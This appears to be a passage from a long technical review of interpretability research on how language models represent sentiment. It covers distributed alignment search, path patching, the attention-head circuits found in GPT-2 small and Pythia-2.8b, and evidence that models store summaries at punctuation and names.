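Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions can reject a genuine representation. In the copying network, the third unit carries *x*. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 with only the second part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only a fifth of the effect remains, so the genuine direction looks illusory by this test.

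That calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its length of 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss even larger, but it restores the output to exactly 5. The test still can't distinguish between directions in the copying network, because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. With a single output, only one direction can affect it, and every shortened vector points along that direction. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. In GPT-2 small, the MLP has up to 768 dimensions that later layers can read, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

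Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the evidence from the MLP. The direction that scored 46.7 per cent flipped only 4.2 per cent of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50 per cent without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so three parts with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

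The two groups agree about the residual stream. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and flipped about 70 per cent of answers by intervening there, compared with 4 per cent in the MLP.

### Which sentiment results the objection affects

Tigges and colleagues patched the residual stream, so the problem with unread MLP dimensions does not apply directly. But each token has its own residual stream, and by a middle layer, attention heads may already have copied an adjective's sentiment to later tokens. Patching the adjective at that layer would not change those copies.

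DAS can exaggerate an effect even when later layers partly read the direction along which positive and negative activations differ. Suppose that this difference is a vector of length 1, and that later layers read sentiment along a direction 60 degrees away from it. Replacing the whole activation, or patching only along the difference, changes what they read by cos 60° = 0.5. Patching along the direction halfway between the two changes it by cos 30° × cos 30° = 0.75. DAS selects the direction with the largest effect, so it would choose the halfway direction and overstate the effect by half. At 90 degrees, the case Makelov and colleagues describe, replacing the whole activation would do nothing, but patching along the halfway direction would still have an effect of 0.5.

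A direction is therefore suspect if it has a larger effect than exchanging the two prompts completely. On the toy reviews, a complete exchange would give about 100 per cent, and DAS gave 109.8 per cent, which suggests that it slightly exaggerated the direction's effect. On the treebank, DAS stayed well below 100 per cent, but it could still have exaggerated the effect, since the true figure could be lower.

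The results from k-means, mean difference and logistic regression are less vulnerable to this problem, because these simpler methods don't use the model's answers and so can't select a direction for its power to change them. Tigges and colleagues included logistic regression as a check for this reason. The directions found by these methods still reversed the model's answers on most toy reviews, and they flipped 15 to 17 per cent of answers on the treebank, compared with 0.6 per cent for a random direction. This is good evidence that the sentiment direction affects the output. Only the DAS result supports the claim that it can flip half the treebank answers. The patching scores don't show whether DAS did better because it found what later layers use, or partly because it found a more effective way to influence them.

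Simpler methods can also give misleading results. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) constructed a small network in which adding the mean difference between two classes changes the decision by activating a unit that is inactive for every real input. They also found that mean-difference patching and DAS both moved activations in language models away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they do not affect the computation in later layers. Adding a penalty for unnatural activations to Boundless DAS reduced the shift without lowering its accuracy.

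The IMDB ablation is more likely to be misleading than the simpler patches, because it used DAS directions and ablation can mislead in the same way as patching. In the copying network, the input 5 gives hidden values (5, 0, 5). Removing the component along the misleading direction changes them to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 2 × (−2.5) + 5 = 0. The network then appears to depend entirely on a direction it does not use. The fall from 100 to 57 per cent could therefore overstate how much Pythia-2.8b relies on the sentiment direction. Repeating the ablation with the mean-difference direction would be a simple check.

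## The attention heads and neurons that carry sentiment

The experiments in the last section changed the residual stream, which sums the outputs of all earlier components, so they could not show which components put sentiment there or which ones read it. To find out, Tigges and colleagues traced one circuit in GPT-2 small and another in Pythia-2.8b.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can't separate a component's own effect from the effects of later components that depend on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention head A outputs 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Head B, in a later layer, copies A's output, and the logit difference is A + 2B, which is 3 for the positive review and −3 for the negative one. If we run the positive review but set A's output to −1, B changes to −1 too, and the logit difference falls to −3. A appears to account for the whole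 score, although two-thirds of it comes from B.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which changes only the signal between chosen components. To measure A's direct effect on the output, we set A to −1 but hold B at 1. The output is then −1 + 2 = 1, a drop of 2. To measure A's effect through B, we let only B receive the changed value. The output is then 1 − 2 = −1, a drop of 4. The two drops add up to the full drop of 6 here, but in a real network they may not add up this way.

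In a transformer the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on its counterpart, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sending head's output taken from the counterpart and every other attention head held at its original output. Save the input that the receiving component gets.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, give the receiver that saved input, and let everything after it respond. The change in the logit difference measures how much the path matters.

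Step 2 doesn't hold the MLPs fixed, so a path that counts as direct may still pass through MLPs that alter the signal.

The receiver can be the final residual stream, which gives a head's direct effect on the output, or an input to another head. A head computes a query at the token it writes to, and a key and a value at each token it can read from. The match between query and key determines how much attention a token gets, and the value determines what the head copies from it.

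Wang and colleagues used path patching to search backwards from the output, on sentences like the ones about Mary and John in the last section. They found the heads with the largest direct effect, examined which tokens those heads attend to, made them the receivers in the next round, and repeated. This identified 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The last heads in the chain copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, while earlier ones detect that "John" occurs twice and steer attention away from it. As *The Same But Different* (2024) points out, path patching by itself only identifies important heads. Researchers have to use other evidence to work out what each head does.

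### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues applied the same search to their review template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 10.4 is head 4 in layer 10.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, four heads (8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4) changed the logit difference by at least 5 per cent. To see what these heads read, the researchers multiplied the attention each token gets by the length of its value vector, because a head can attend strongly to a token and still copy almost nothing from it. Three of the heads attended mostly to the adjective and the verb. But 8.5 attended mainly to the second "movie", and 9.2 attended to it as well as to the adjective. "Movie" has no sentiment of its own, so an earlier component must have put sentiment information at that position.

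They therefore searched again with heads 8.5 and 9.2 as the receivers and found heads 7.1 and 7.5, which attend from the second "movie" back to the adjective and the verb. Patching the signal from 7.1 to the receivers shifted the logit difference by 7 per cent, and patching the signal from 7.5 shifted it by 4 per cent. Patching at other tokens had no comparable effect. Lower thresholds added three weaker heads, 6.4, 9.10 and 11.9.

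| Heads | Write to | Read from |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | second "movie" | adjective and verb |
| 8.5, 9.10 | "is" | second "movie" |
| 9.2 | "is" | adjective and second "movie" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | "is" | adjective and verb |

Sentiment thus reaches the last word by two routes, one directly from the emotional words and one through "movie". The second route is consistent with the order of the layers, because a head can read only what earlier layers have written. The heads that write to "movie" are in layers 6 and 7, and the heads that read from it are in layers 8 and 9.

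A separate activation-patching experiment supports the finding that sentiment information passes through "movie" on its way to the final token. Among the positions before the final token, the output of attention heads mattered only at the second "movie", where the residual stream mattered in layers 8 and 9. At the adjective and the verb, the answer did not depend on anything that other components had added. The model evidently doesn't need context to represent the sentiment of those words in this template, which is unsurprising because none of them is negated.

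Single heads have small effects. A shift of 7 per cent would be far too small to change an answer, and the total of nine depends on where the researchers set the threshold. They give individual effects in the text only for heads 7.1 and 7.5.

### How much of the circuit's signal lies along the direction

The heads could be carrying the sentiment direction or some other property that distinguishes "perfect" from "horrible". To find out which, Tigges and colleagues patched the circuit at the adjective and the verb, once along only the sentiment direction and once along all directions.

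| What they patched | Answers flipped | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction only | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

A 75 per cent drop that flips 97 per cent of answers makes sense on the scale described in the last section, where a 50 per cent drop brings the logit difference to zero. If 75 per cent were a plain percentage, the right answer would usually still be ahead. On the scale from the last section, a logit difference of +3 would fall to about −0.3 with the sentiment direction alone and to −1.5 with all directions. The sentiment direction produces nearly three-quarters of the shift, but it flips far fewer answers because it leaves the average logit difference close to zero, with many reviews still on the original side.

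Tigges and colleagues conclude that the direction accounts for most of the circuit's function. The remaining quarter comes from information about the adjective and verb that lies outside the direction. Du and colleagues later found such information in other models.

### The story about parties in Pythia-2.8b

A film review has one subject, but a harder task uses stories about two people, one of whom "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible" while the other loves and joins them. Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with, for example, "John feels very". The test compares the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". Because each story contains both attitudes, a running total of sentiment would not help, and the model has to connect the right feeling to the right person. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model tested that could do this.

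Comparing each story with a version in which the two people swap preferences showed that five heads had the largest direct effect on the answer: 12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5. At the last token, "very", these heads attended most to the repeated name or to "feels". From those two tokens, the most attention went to the comma after the relevant phrase, as in "John hates parties,".

| Step | Heads |
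|---|---|
| From the comma to the repeated name and "feels" | 12.2, 12.17, 14.4, 20.10 |
| From the repeated name and "feels" to "very" | 12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10, 22.5 |

Head 12.17 does only the first step and is by far the most important of the heads that do it. Heads 17.19 and 22.5 do only the second. Head 17.19 also attends to the full stops after the sentences about preferences, while head 22.5 attends almost exclusively to "feels".

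Heads 12.2, 14.4 and 20.10 can do both because each head works on every token in parallel. At the repeated "John", 14.4 can read the comma, and at "very" it can read what a head in layer 12 wrote to "John". But heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so any sentiment that 12.2 reads from "John" at the last token must come from a layer before 12. The circuit doesn't show which component wrote it.

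To check whether the comma mattered, Tigges and colleagues patched the paths from each token to the values of heads 12.2 and 12.17. The paths from the commas had the largest effect. The 2023 preprint, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, concludes that these heads rely "partially" on the comma, while the 2024 paper uses "primarily" for the same experiment. The next section covers how much of the whole effect passes through commas.

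The model may also use partly different heads to read sentiment from commas than from phrases. When the researchers patched the commas and the phrases before them separately, some heads responded mainly to the commas, others mainly to the phrases, and one responded strongly to both. If heads attended to any token that carried sentiment, we would expect more of them to respond to both.

Tigges and colleagues did not fully trace how the circuit moves sentiment from "hates" to the comma. They also did not explain how a head at the repeated "John" attends to the comma in John's sentence rather than the one in Mary's. Where the head attends depends on its queries and keys, but the path-patching test of the comma covered only values.

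### Neurons that write to the direction

MLPs also write to the residual stream. Each active neuron adds a multiple of a fixed output vector. Nanda computed the cosine between the sentiment direction and the output vectors of GPT-2 small's neurons. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector would typically have a cosine of about ±0.04 with that direction. Most neurons had low cosines, but the distribution has long tails that extend to about ±0.4.

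He looked up some of the neurons in the tails on Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts on which each neuron is most active. Four of them respond to rather specific combinations of words:

- neuron 1605 in layer 3, to "hesitate" after a negation
- neuron 671 in layer 5, to negative words after contractions such as "didn't"
- neuron 828 in layer 6, apparently to "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative
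- neuron 1237 in layer 6, to "but" after "not bad"

All four seem to mark places where the sentiment of a text differs from that of its individual words, or is about to change.

Nanda traced the inputs of the "hesitate" neuron by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split the neuron's input into a contribution from each earlier component. The difference in input between the two sentences came mainly from attention heads 1.0, 3.10 and 3.11 and the MLP in layer 2.

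Head 1.0 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". Only a few neurons in the MLP contributed much. One of them, neuron 1154, responds to words such as "no" and "don't". It is active at "hesitate" after "always" but inactive after "not". Plausibly, head 1.0 moves information about "not" to "hesitate", which suppresses neuron 1154 at that token and helps activate neuron 1605 one layer later.

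This is one neuron in one pair of sentences. Adding up contributions without intervening on the model shows what feeds the neuron, but not how much the neuron changes the model's answer. The researchers call these examples anecdotal.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that attention heads in early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B move information about "not" to the word it negates, as head 1.0 appears to do. The model then mostly constructs a new meaning for the negated phrase, though it also partly suppresses the original one. Merely adding "not" to the word's vector doesn't explain the result.

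*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces negation in GPT-2 small to a small set of heads, including 5.11, which is neither in the sentiment circuit nor among the main inputs to the "hesitate" neuron. Ablating these heads made the model much less sensitive to negation on the study's own sentences. The same ablation moved the score the opposite way on a second dataset, so a head's role can evidently depend on the text used to test it.

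### How complete the circuits are

That dependence matters for the sentiment circuits because Tigges and colleagues found both using templates. The review template has eight verbs, and the party stories use only "loves", "hates", "joins" and "avoids". Some experiments used just 16 stories. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, argue that a circuit explains behaviour on a particular dataset and generally won't carry over to another. Heads 10.1 and 11.9 in the GPT-2 circuit, for example, read emotional words in the review template but copy names in Wang and colleagues' sentences, so the term "sentiment heads" describes what they do in one kind of sentence.

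Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also developed a stricter test for circuits. They keep the original input only on the paths included in an explanation, feed a different text into all the others, and check whether the output stays the same. They tested a well-known explanation of how a small two-layer transformer repeats earlier text. In this explanation, one first-layer head records which token came before each token, and second-layer heads use that record to find what followed the current token last time. These paths accounted for only 28 per cent of the second-layer heads' effect. Adding some paths through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 49 per cent.

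Tigges and colleagues report no such test. Patching the circuit flipped 97 per cent of answers, which is good evidence that the patch captures most of what matters in the review template, but it doesn't confirm that the signal travels between the heads along the paths they describe.

Backup heads are another reason to expect that the sentiment circuit is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. A search that patches one head at a time in an intact model can miss such backups. Even after adding eight of them to the circuit, Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Tigges and colleagues say they probably missed some circuitry, possibly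 because of this kind of self-repair.

The sentiment study's largest omission is probably the MLPs, since apart from the few neurons above, it looked almost only at attention heads. In Wang and colleagues' task, the model still did well after the removal of any one MLP beyond the first layer, but removing all of them left it unable to do the task at all. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a similar limit for subject-verb agreement, where patching attention heads alone left a substantial part of the effect unexplained. For sentiment, a diagram of nine heads does not show whether the MLPs merely pass the signal on or do much of the combining of words themselves.

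### Work on layers and sparse features since 2025

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, covered more kinds of sentence by patching whole layers instead of heads. He swapped activations between sentences with different sentiment and measured the effect with a linear probe on the last layer. In layers 0 to 3, the effect of a sentiment word varied little with the rest of the sentence. This fits the nine-head circuit, in which the emotional words have their effect without relying on other components.

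Hatua also built 8,000 pairs of sentences in which context changes the sentiment, for example through negation or sarcasm. He had expected the middle layers to matter most, but layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46 per cent of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39 per cent and layers 0 to 3 for 15 per cent. But the method may favour late layers, because a change made in the last layer reaches the probe at full strength, while later layers can weaken or undo a change made earlier. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that heads in layers 6 and 7 write sentiment to "movie".

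*APP* (2025) notes that tracing circuits head by head in larger models takes a lot of compute, because each path needs its own runs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes attribution patching, a shortcut that uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. Automated versions score every connection in the model and keep the strongest.

Researchers can also build circuits from sparse features instead of heads and neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how to estimate a feature's contribution to an output score by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the score changes with that activation. If a hypothetical feature for mild disappointment has an activation of 2, and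 the logit difference falls by 0.5 per unit of activation, the feature contributes about −1. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so researchers still have to check the shortlisted connections by patching or ablation. The resulting circuit also depends on how the autoencoder learned its features.

With such a circuit for sentiment, researchers could see what a head like 7.1 moves to "movie" and so test Tigges and colleagues' suspicion that their direction combines several more specific ones. Studies of named emotions make that suspicion more plausible. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) identifies heads that drive particular emotions, and *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds groups of heads shared only by sadness, anger and fear.

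## Sentiment stored at punctuation and names

In both circuits, attention heads moved sentiment to tokens that have none of their own, and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif. By their definition, a model must store information at a token that does not inherently carry it, such as a comma, a full stop or the noun "movie", and that information must affect how well the model does a task.

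The path patching in the last section is the evidence that the model stores sentiment at nouns and names, such as the second "movie" and the repeated "John". Tigges and colleagues also measured how much of the total effect passes through punctuation. They call punctuation a partial information bottleneck because the model can still read some of the sentiment directly from the emotional words.

### Freezing the attention patterns

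The measurement uses the party stories, where the model predicts whether John feels "excited" or "nervous". A straightforward test replaces the activations at the commas with those from a version of the story with the preferences swapped, but this can change which tokens the attention heads attend to as well as the information they read from those tokens.

An attention head's output at a token is a weighted sum, Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *v*ⱼ is the value at an earlier token *j* and *a*ⱼ is the share of attention that token gets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a head at the repeated "John" gives 0.8 of its attention to the comma after "John loves parties". If the comma's value is 1 and all the other values are 0, the output is 0.8. Changing the comma's value to −1 makes the output −0.8, a drop of 1.6. But if the change also alters the comma's key, so that the comma gets only 0.1 of the attention,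 the output is −0.1 and the drop is only 0.9. We would then underestimate how much the comma contributes to the head's output in an ordinary run.

Tigges and colleagues therefore froze the attention patterns. They kept every *a*ⱼ from the unpatched run and exchanged only the values, so each new value received the same weight as the one it replaced. As a result, the test leaves out any effect that sentiment has by redirecting attention.

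They made three runs in Pythia-2.8b:

| Values exchanged | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases before the commas, such as "John hates parties" | −38% |
| The two commas and two full stops | −37% |
| All values | −75% |

In the first run, Tigges and colleagues held the values at the commas and full stops fixed when they changed the phrases, because the phrases would otherwise have passed their new sentiment on to the punctuation. The direct route from the phrases and the route through punctuation have about equal effects in this model, and these add up to the effect of exchanging all the values. The researchers conclude that half the effect of the phrases passes through punctuation.

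The preprint, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gives the same three figures but says that the second run exchanged only the commas. If the later description is right, some of the 37 per cent comes from the full stops.

### The effect of distance

Tigges and colleagues then shortened each preference to a sentence such as "John loves parties." and added irrelevant text after it, for example about John's red hat and where he wears it. They compared the effect of exchanging the values at the full stops with the effect of exchanging them at the words before. The last column below converts their ratio into a share, assuming that the two effects add up:

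| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops divided by effect of words | Share of the full stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

As the text between the preference and the question gets longer, the answer depends more on the full stops relative to the words. The paper doesn't report the two effects separately, so the full stops may matter more, or the words may just matter less.

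Tigges and colleagues suggest that the motif could matter more as models handle longer texts. That is a large extrapolation from four data points on one template, since 22 tokens is about one long sentence.

The row without filler has a ratio of 0.29, far below the 0.97 (37 divided by 38) of the original stories, even though the model is the same and the stories are very similar. The original stories have commas as well as full stops, and more words after each comma. So even within Pythia-2.8b, the share that passes through punctuation depends heavily on how the story is written.

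### Removing sentiment at commas in the treebank

The party stories put a comma right after each preference, which makes the comma a convenient place to store sentiment. Commas have no such fixed position in the treebank's film-review sentences. Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" to each of these sentences and kept those that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Accuracy therefore starts at 100 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

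To remove everything a comma had stored, the researchers used mean ablation, replacing the comma's whole vector in every layer with the average vector of all commas at that layer. They found the sentiment directions with distributed alignment search (DAS).

| What they removed, in every layer | Drop in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, at all tokens | under 1% | over 99% |
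| Sentiment direction, at all tokens | 71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Whole vector, at commas only | 17% | 81% |

The preprint's abstract reports the same results as losses of 76 and 36 per cent of above-chance accuracy. The model starts 50 points above chance. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere lowers accuracy by 38 points, or 76 per cent of that margin, and removing it at commas lowers accuracy by 18 points, or 36 per cent. The loss at commas is therefore 18/38, or 47 per cent, of the total loss, which is the "nearly half" in the abstract.

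By logit difference, however, the commas account for only 18/71, or 25 per cent, of the effect. Accuracy falls only when an answer changes. If "Positive" leads by 0.2 in some sentence, losing 0.3 changes the answer, and losing another 2 makes no further difference to accuracy. A modest ablation can therefore flip many of the close cases, leaving fewer for a much larger one to flip. Both figures are correct, but the commas carry nearly half of the sentiment effect only when it is measured by accuracy.

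The last row of the table is the most reassuring, because it doesn't depend on DAS, which can exaggerate a direction's effect. Replacing everything at the commas caused a 19-point drop, so the model was using something stored there. Removing only the sentiment direction had almost the same effect, which suggests that little else at the commas mattered for this task.

Tigges and colleagues did not remove the sentiment direction at other neutral words, such as "the" or "of", which would have been a useful control. If that had lowered performance by as many points, the experiment would show that sentiment spreads to neutral tokens in general, rather than to commas in particular.

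### Seven models compared

Tigges and colleagues repeated the three patching runs on the party stories in six more models. The last column shows the effect of the punctuation divided by the effect of exchanging everything.

| Model | Everything | Phrases only | Punctuation only | Punctuation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 45% |
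| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 65% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 28% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 25% |

These figures are probably percentage changes in the logit difference, so −100 per cent brings it to zero and −200 per cent reverses it completely. Elsewhere the paper uses 100 per cent to mean a complete reversal, but on that scale Qwen-1.8b would have overshot by 81 per cent. If the figures are percentage changes, exchanging the punctuation alone never reverses the average answer. It comes closest in Mistral-7b, where "excited" and "nervous" end up with equal logits on average.

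Punctuation has a clear effect in all seven models, which is good evidence that the motif is not peculiar to Pythia. The strength of the effect varies a lot, with punctuation mattering about six times as much as the phrases in Mistral-7b but less than the phrases in Gemma-2b. Punctuation's share shows no consistent trend with model size. It is higher in the larger Gemma model but lower in the larger Pythia and Qwen models.

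The shares for punctuation and the phrases add up to the whole only in Pythia-2.8b. They total 72 to 79 per cent in five of the other models and only 47 per cent in Qwen-7b. The figure of half therefore applies only to Pythia-2.8b. In the other models, a low share for punctuation does not imply a high share for the phrases. In Qwen-7b, the phrases' share is 22 per cent, even smaller than punctuation's.

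The gap may exist because the phrase and the comma carry the same information, so changing only one of them has little effect. The missing effect could also come from words outside both groups, such as "and avoids them whenever possible", which follow the comma and also reveal the preference. Tigges and colleagues describe the first run as changing the phrases before the commas and the third as changing all the values. If this is literally true, only the third run changed the words after the comma.

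### Attention to punctuation in BERT

Well before the sentiment study, researchers had noticed that transformers attend heavily to punctuation. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, a model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. BERT's input has a special marker at the start and a separator after each passage. On 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia, heads in the early layers tended to attend to the start marker, those in the middle layers to the separators, and those in the late layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of all attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly.

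Tigges and colleagues compare their summary positions with BERT's start marker, which classifiers use as a summary of the whole input, and cite Clark and colleagues' study as having observed the phenomenon there. The study supports the comparison for the start marker. In the last layer, the marker's attention was spread about as widely as if it were divided equally among 49 tokens, and Clark and colleagues interpret this as the marker gathering a representation of the whole input.

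Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to a separator is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. They also considered whether separators collect information from a passage, but doubted it because a separator would then have to attend to the passage's words, and over 90 per cent of the attention from separators went to separators. Heads also seemed to attend to separators when their usual function didn't apply. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators hardly affected the model's predictions.

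Heavy attention to a comma is weak evidence that the model stores information there. Tigges and colleagues have better evidence, because changing the values at the commas changed the model's answers.

### Label words and true statements

Models also collect information at other tokens and for tasks other than sentiment. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that contain a few solved examples, such as a review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", and end with a new case to classify. They blocked attention from the label words to the text before them in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, but blocking it in the last five had little effect. Blocking attention from random other words also had little effect; the comma experiments lack this kind of control. In later layers, the attention each label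 word received predicted well which label the model would choose.

They then replaced the examples with the stored activations of only the label words and formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". GPT-J's average accuracy over four tasks fell only from 56.8 to 55.6 per cent. With random words in place of the label words, it fell to 31.5 per cent, but the best of 20 random sets reached 52.3, so some other words evidently hold much of the same information. The label words alone were not enough, because without the formatting the model tended to answer with common words such as "the".

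A label word such as "Positive" has a sentiment of its own, so it isn't strictly a summary position. But Wang and colleagues got similar results with labels unrelated to the categories, and their tasks included news topics and question types as well as sentiment and emotion.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a pattern for truth that is closer to the comma results. They gave LLaMA-2 models a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and patched in activations from the true version about Toronto. The activations that mattered were at the city's name, the last word of the statement, the full stop after it, and the end of the prompt. By the last word and the full stop, the model has processed the whole statement, so the activations there can represent whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark used activations at the full stop for most of their later experiments.

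Truth is also easier to measure at the full stop than at the last word, where the largest differences between vectors sometimes reflected the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether they were true or false. A full stop is always the same token, so differences in its vector come from the context. Sentiment is easier to measure at a comma for the same reason.

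The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters stored information at the full stop in this way, but the 70-billion-parameter model did so only for statements about cities, not for translations of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark describe its use of punctuation as dependent on context. This fits the uneven results for sentiment and doesn't support the idea that larger models summarize more consistently.

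### How far models depend on punctuation

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much context a single token holds by testing how easily the preceding text can be reconstructed from it. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the text from that vector. On Wikipedia extracts, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions and nouns the worst, in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

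The comma experiment did not include a control that removed sentiment at "the". If "the" holds as much context as a comma, removing sentiment there might well have lowered accuracy too. However, the reconstruction is a kind of probe, so it shows only that the information is available.

To test whether such tokens matter, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted all punctuation from the input of four models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, which scatters the relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. When they used GPT-4o to delete only punctuation and common words that it classified as unnecessary for the meaning, accuracy still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong.

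The larger losses on long texts are consistent with the distance experiment, but the two tests differ in much more than length. Deleting a comma makes the text harder to parse and less like the training data, so the drops could overstate how much the models rely on punctuation as storage. They could also understate it, because the model can store the information at the next word instead.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, changed the activations rather than the text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set activations to zero, one layer at a time. Punctuation counted as necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the activations at the full stops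 and question mark, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed all the others.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24, and in none of Gemma's. These counts may exaggerate how much the models differ in their reliance on punctuation, because much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient by itself in the last five layers. The question mark is the last token in the example prompts, and a model of this kind produces its answer from the last token. Late in the network, that token must hold whatever the answer depends on, whether or not it is punctuation.

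In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when every token except the question mark was zeroed, but low when only the full stops were. Restoring more of the other tokens gradually lowered accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. Whatever the reason, this means that a drop in accuracy after zeroing the full stops doesn't prove that the answer was stored there.

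Their experiment with swapping single full stops is more informative. They ran one prompt that began "Dave is nice." and another that began "Ben is purple.", copied the activation at the second prompt's first full stop into the first prompt, and asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the answers matched the copied sentence about 60 per cent of the time at layer 4, but only about 20 per cent of the time at most layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. Swapping the words of the sentence without its full stop worked in the earliest layers and stopped working at about the layer where swapping the full stop began to work. We would expect this if the model moves the content of a sentence to the full stop in the first few layers.

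Chauhan and colleagues found that exchanging the full stop in Gemma had almost no effect. In Tigges and colleagues' stories, however, punctuation accounted for 28 per cent of the effect in Gemma-2b and 43 per cent in Gemma-7b. The models may be from different generations, since Chauhan and colleagues cite the report on Gemma 2. Their model was also fine-tuned, and its task was logic. We can't tell which of these differences matters without an experiment that changes one at a time.

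Chauhan and colleagues suspect that models with longer context windows rely less on full stops, roughly the opposite of what Tigges and colleagues expected. But Chauhan and colleagues' own figures do not support this. DeepSeek was the one that responded to the exchange, though its window is 16,000 tokens and Gemma's is 8,000.

### A summary of sentiment or of everything

The comma experiments measured only sentiment, so they can't show whether a comma stores just a label such as "positive" or a broader record of the text from which the model can also read sentiment. The other studies favour the broader record. A decoder can partly reconstruct the preceding text from punctuation, and LLaMA-2 stores information about truth there. In the full-stop exchange, the answer to "Is Ben purple?" depended on a particular person and colour, which sentiment alone couldn't provide.

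The existence of a sentiment direction at commas doesn't count against this. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that they could closely approximate the vectors in several language models by a formula that records each word together with its role:

*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ stands for a word and *r*ᵢ for its role, such as subject or verb. ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other, and *W* and *b* convert the sum into the model's coordinates. Without the roles, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. McCoy and colleagues could also edit the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

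Suppose the comma after "John loves parties" holds a record of this kind. Changing "loves" to "hates" then changes the comma's vector by

*W*((*f*_hates − *f*_loves) ⊗ *r*_verb)

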